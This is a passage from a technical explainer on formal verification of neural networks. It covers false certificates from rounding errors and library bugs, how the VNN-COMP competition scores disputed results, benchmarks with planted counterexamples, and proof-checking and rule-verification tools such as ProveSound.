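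The property being verified concerns replacement networks, which researchers use to interpret a language model. A replacement network imitates part of a layer using features that people can label. The verifier bounds the largest difference between the replacement's output and the original's over the whole input set. For GPT-2, the certified bounds were large, especially in later layers. Attacks also found large differences, so looseness is not the only reason the bounds were large.

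Here too, retraining the replacement network for layer 6 on the verifier's bounds reduced the certified difference, by about 90%. However, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed active when the sentence was reworded. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token for 21% of the sentences.

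Ladner and Althoff propose combining proofs about each block of layers into a proof for the whole model. For each block, a verifier would show that every input in a box B produces an output in the next block's box B′. If this holds for every block and the first box contains all the rewordings, the combined proof covers the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set they could verify was about five times too small for this.

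## Checking that the certificates are valid

All the coverage figures so far count each certificate as a success and assume that its proof is valid. But a verifier that is sound in theory can still certify unsafe queries because of a bug or rounding error, and each false certificate raises the count as much as a valid one.

In the invented set of 100 queries, the verifier certified 56 and left six unsafe ones open. If a fault made it certify three of those six, it would report 59 certificates, three of them false. The lower bound on coverage would rise from 56 ÷ 76 (74%) to 59 ÷ 76 (78%), which would look plausible because the true coverage is 80%.

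If a verifier certifies 80% of safe queries and, by mistake, 5% of unsafe ones, a larger share of its certificates will be wrong when fewer queries are safe.

| Safe queries out of 1,000 | Valid certificates | False certificates | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 560 | 15 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |

Running an attack first reduces these numbers, because the verifier then never reaches the queries whose violations are easy to find.

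### Where errors come from

The bounds in the worked examples are exact numbers, but a computer keeps only about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. If the exact upper bound on an output is 5.0000001 and the limit is 5, single precision stores the bound as 5, and the verifier wrongly reports a proof. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up after each operation. The stored bound then becomes about 5.0000005, which is above the limit, so the verifier does not report a proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim that it has floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor.

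Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would analyze the network as a mathematical formula, but the deployed network is a program that rounds. In double precision, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The weighted sums in a network also depend on the order of addition, which varies with hardware and software, and sometimes between two runs on the same machine. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound for the deployed network.

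One safeguard is to accept a certificate only if its margin exceeds a bound on the network's total rounding error. Adding n products in single precision, in any order, changes the result by at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs whose products have absolute values totalling 50, that is 0.003. If the bound carries these errors through every layer, the certificate also covers the deployed program, as long as the program computes its sums in the assumed precision. Szász and colleagues mention another option, deploying the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error can have a known bound.

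A mundane programming fault can produce false certificates. An average-pooling layer slides a window over a grid of values and outputs the average at each position, and its designer chooses the window's width and the step between positions. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, was written as if the width and step were always equal. When they differed, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) traced false certificates from both tools to this fault, which the library's developers have since fixed. A user who checked one tool against the other could have seen them agree on a wrong answer. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA.

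Zhou and colleagues also obtained false certificates from the 2023 version of Marabou for vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

A verifier can also prove the wrong property because it misreads the specification file. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the accepted syntax differed slightly from tool to tool. Suppose a file describes a counterexample by y₁ ≥ y₀. A parser that reads this as y₁ > y₀ ignores ties, so the tool may certify a network that is unsafe under the file's definition. The opposite mistake can produce a false violation but not a false certificate, because the tool then has to rule out ties that the file allows. Version 2.0 comes with parsers for several programming languages.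 These should remove most of the disagreements, although a fault in a shared parser would affect every tool that uses it.

### How the competition settles disputes

When one tool in VNN-COMP reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second tool has to supply a counterexample. The organizers run the network on the submitted input themselves and ignore whatever output the tool reported. In 2026 they used a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running network files. The input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the output then decides between three cases:

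- If the output also satisfies the counterexample condition exactly, the violation is real and any tool that reported a proof is wrong.
- If the output misses the condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool receives full points, but its counterexample cannot be used to penalise a proof.
- If the output misses by more, the reported violation is incorrect.

The middle class allows for small differences between a tool's arithmetic and the reference run's. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run rounds too, so a counterexample very close to the limit might fall into a different class on another machine.

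A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 queries correctly but made 86 errors, so its total was negative and its benchmark score was zero.

The organizers publish one count per tool for the regular track, which combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
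|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These errors are not all false certificates. Agate's developer blames part of its result on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, and its results on the image-generation benchmark support this. Agate made 18 errors in 21 queries there, but other tools proved 8 of the 21 safe, so at least five of its errors were on safe queries and could not have been false certificates. NeuralSAT's published count does not separate false certificates from invalid counterexamples. If all 94 of its errors were false certificates, they would make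 up about 5% of the proofs it reported, given the 1,639 that the organizers accepted.

### False certificates that nobody refutes

The penalty for a false certificate applies only if some tool finds a counterexample. Let q be the probability that a reported proof is false, and d the probability that someone finds a counterexample if it is. The expected score for reporting the proof is

10(1 − qd) − 150qd = 10 − 160qd,

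which beats the zero points for "unknown" whenever qd is below 1/16. If counterexamples are so well hidden that d is only 10%, reporting a proof pays even when it is 60% likely to be false. The heavy penalty is therefore weakest on the hardest queries, where a user has the fewest other ways to check the answer.

A high score doesn't show that a tool proved its answers. SobolBox's "unsat" answers came from sampling, so they certified nothing even when they were right. The organizers counted 204 of them as correct, including the answers to all 59 safe queries in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, where SobolBox shared the top score with tools that had actual proofs.

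No tool found a counterexample on the vision-transformer benchmark, so ACT's 200 unchecked proofs earned the full score of 100, while α,β-CROWN's 123 earned 61.5. There is precedent for doubting such a result, as Zhou and colleagues recount that Marabou reported 100% on this benchmark in 2023 and that problems with an external solver later proved to have made its results unsound.

An empty error record has the same weakness, because it shows only that no competitor refuted any of the tool's certificates. Vibecheck finished second in 2026 and does not appear in the error table, which is encouraging given that its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, but its certificates could still contain errors that no competitor caught.

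### Queries with known answers

A benchmark designer can avoid relying on competitors by planting a counterexample in each query, so that any verifier that certifies the query is wrong. Zhou and colleagues chose a point near the edge of the permitted box around an input, then trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. They then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every query whose counterexample these attacks found. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 remained.

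With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified 10 of the 206, all on networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29. None of the tested tools found a violation in any of those 29 cases, so comparing the tools' answers would not have exposed the errors. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified none, though neither could read the vision transformers.

The competition now includes a benchmark based on this idea. Kaulen and colleagues report that every query in its 2025 edition was unsafe, so any "unsat" answer probably indicated a bug. The 2026 edition also contains safe queries. α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error in the regular track on this edition, although the tool's own team had proposed the benchmark. The organizers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future editions, so that they could identify a false certificate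 even if no competitor refuted it.

These tests take little computation, because Zhou and colleagues' networks have only 10 to 75 inputs and each run has a 100-second limit. But a verifier could pass all 206 tests and still have faults, for example in how it handles a type of layer that none of the 26 networks contains.

Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the verifier's computed bounds. If any value falls outside its bounds by more than rounding error, the verifier has a fault. This test works even when nobody knows whether the query is safe.

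### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof-producing verifier writes down its reasoning so that a separate program can check it. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* describes the form this can take for linear constraints. In the running example, h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 2x), and the property is 2h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5. After a split at x = 0, any counterexample in the half where x ≥ 0 would have to satisfy

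h₁ − x ≤ 0
2x − h₂ ≤ 0
h₂ − 2h₁ ≤ −0.5

The first two constraints come from the network and the third from the negated property. Multiplying them by 2, 1 and 1 respectively and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The three multipliers form a Farkas certificate, which is the proof for this half. In general, for constraints Av ≤ b, the checker confirms that no multiplier in the list λ is negative, that λᵀA = 0 and that λᵀb < 0.

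Finding good multipliers can take a large optimisation program and a graphics processor, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can therefore be short enough for people to review line by line, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. It must also confirm that the constraints follow from the network file and that the pieces cover the whole input set. If the verifier has a fault, the checker rejects the proof and the query becomes "unknown", so the fault lowers coverage instead of inflating it. A checker that relies on the verifier's own parser would still repeat any misreading of the specification. The proof also still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic.

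A proof gets longer as the number of pieces grows, since each piece needs its own list of multipliers. Reluplex's proofs of the first ACAS Xu property averaged about 37,000 splits, so a comparable proof would contain tens of thousands of lists. Every hidden range used in a triangle relaxation also needs a proof. Multipliers from a floating-point computation rarely cancel the variables exactly, so the verifier has to correct them first. *Incremental Certificate Learning* describes a design and planned experiments but gives no running times. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof production is tied to a particular verifier and cannot be used to test most others. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers a longer-term goal for the competition.

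### Verifying the bounding rules

Checking proofs adds work to every query, but the rules that a verifier uses to compute bounds need checking only once. Until recently, researchers did this by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProveSound, which automates the task. The verifier's designer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, in which all of DeepPoly takes 20 lines. For each type of layer, ProveSound then uses a logical solver to check whether any values could satisfy the bounds on the layer's inputs but break the bounds on its output.

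The upper line for an unstable ReLU with input s between l and u is u(s − l)/(u − l). Suppose a designer leaves out a term and writes us/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the faulty line gives 0.5 at s = 1, which is below the ReLU's output of 1, so it is not a valid upper bound. A solver can automatically find values that make a bounding rule fail like this. If no such values exist for any of the rules, the rules are sound.

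The rules must hold for every network, but a solver cannot check every network individually, so ProveSound uses a "symbolic" network. Its unspecified neurons and connections represent every part of a network to which a rule could apply. One successful check therefore covers networks with any number of layers.

The result applies to the rules as written in ConstraintFlow. ProveSound does not check the large general-purpose programs in which libraries such as auto_LiRPA implement their rules. It could prove a rule for average pooling sound and still miss the fault that Zhou and colleagues found, if the library's code applied that rule with the wrong step between windows.
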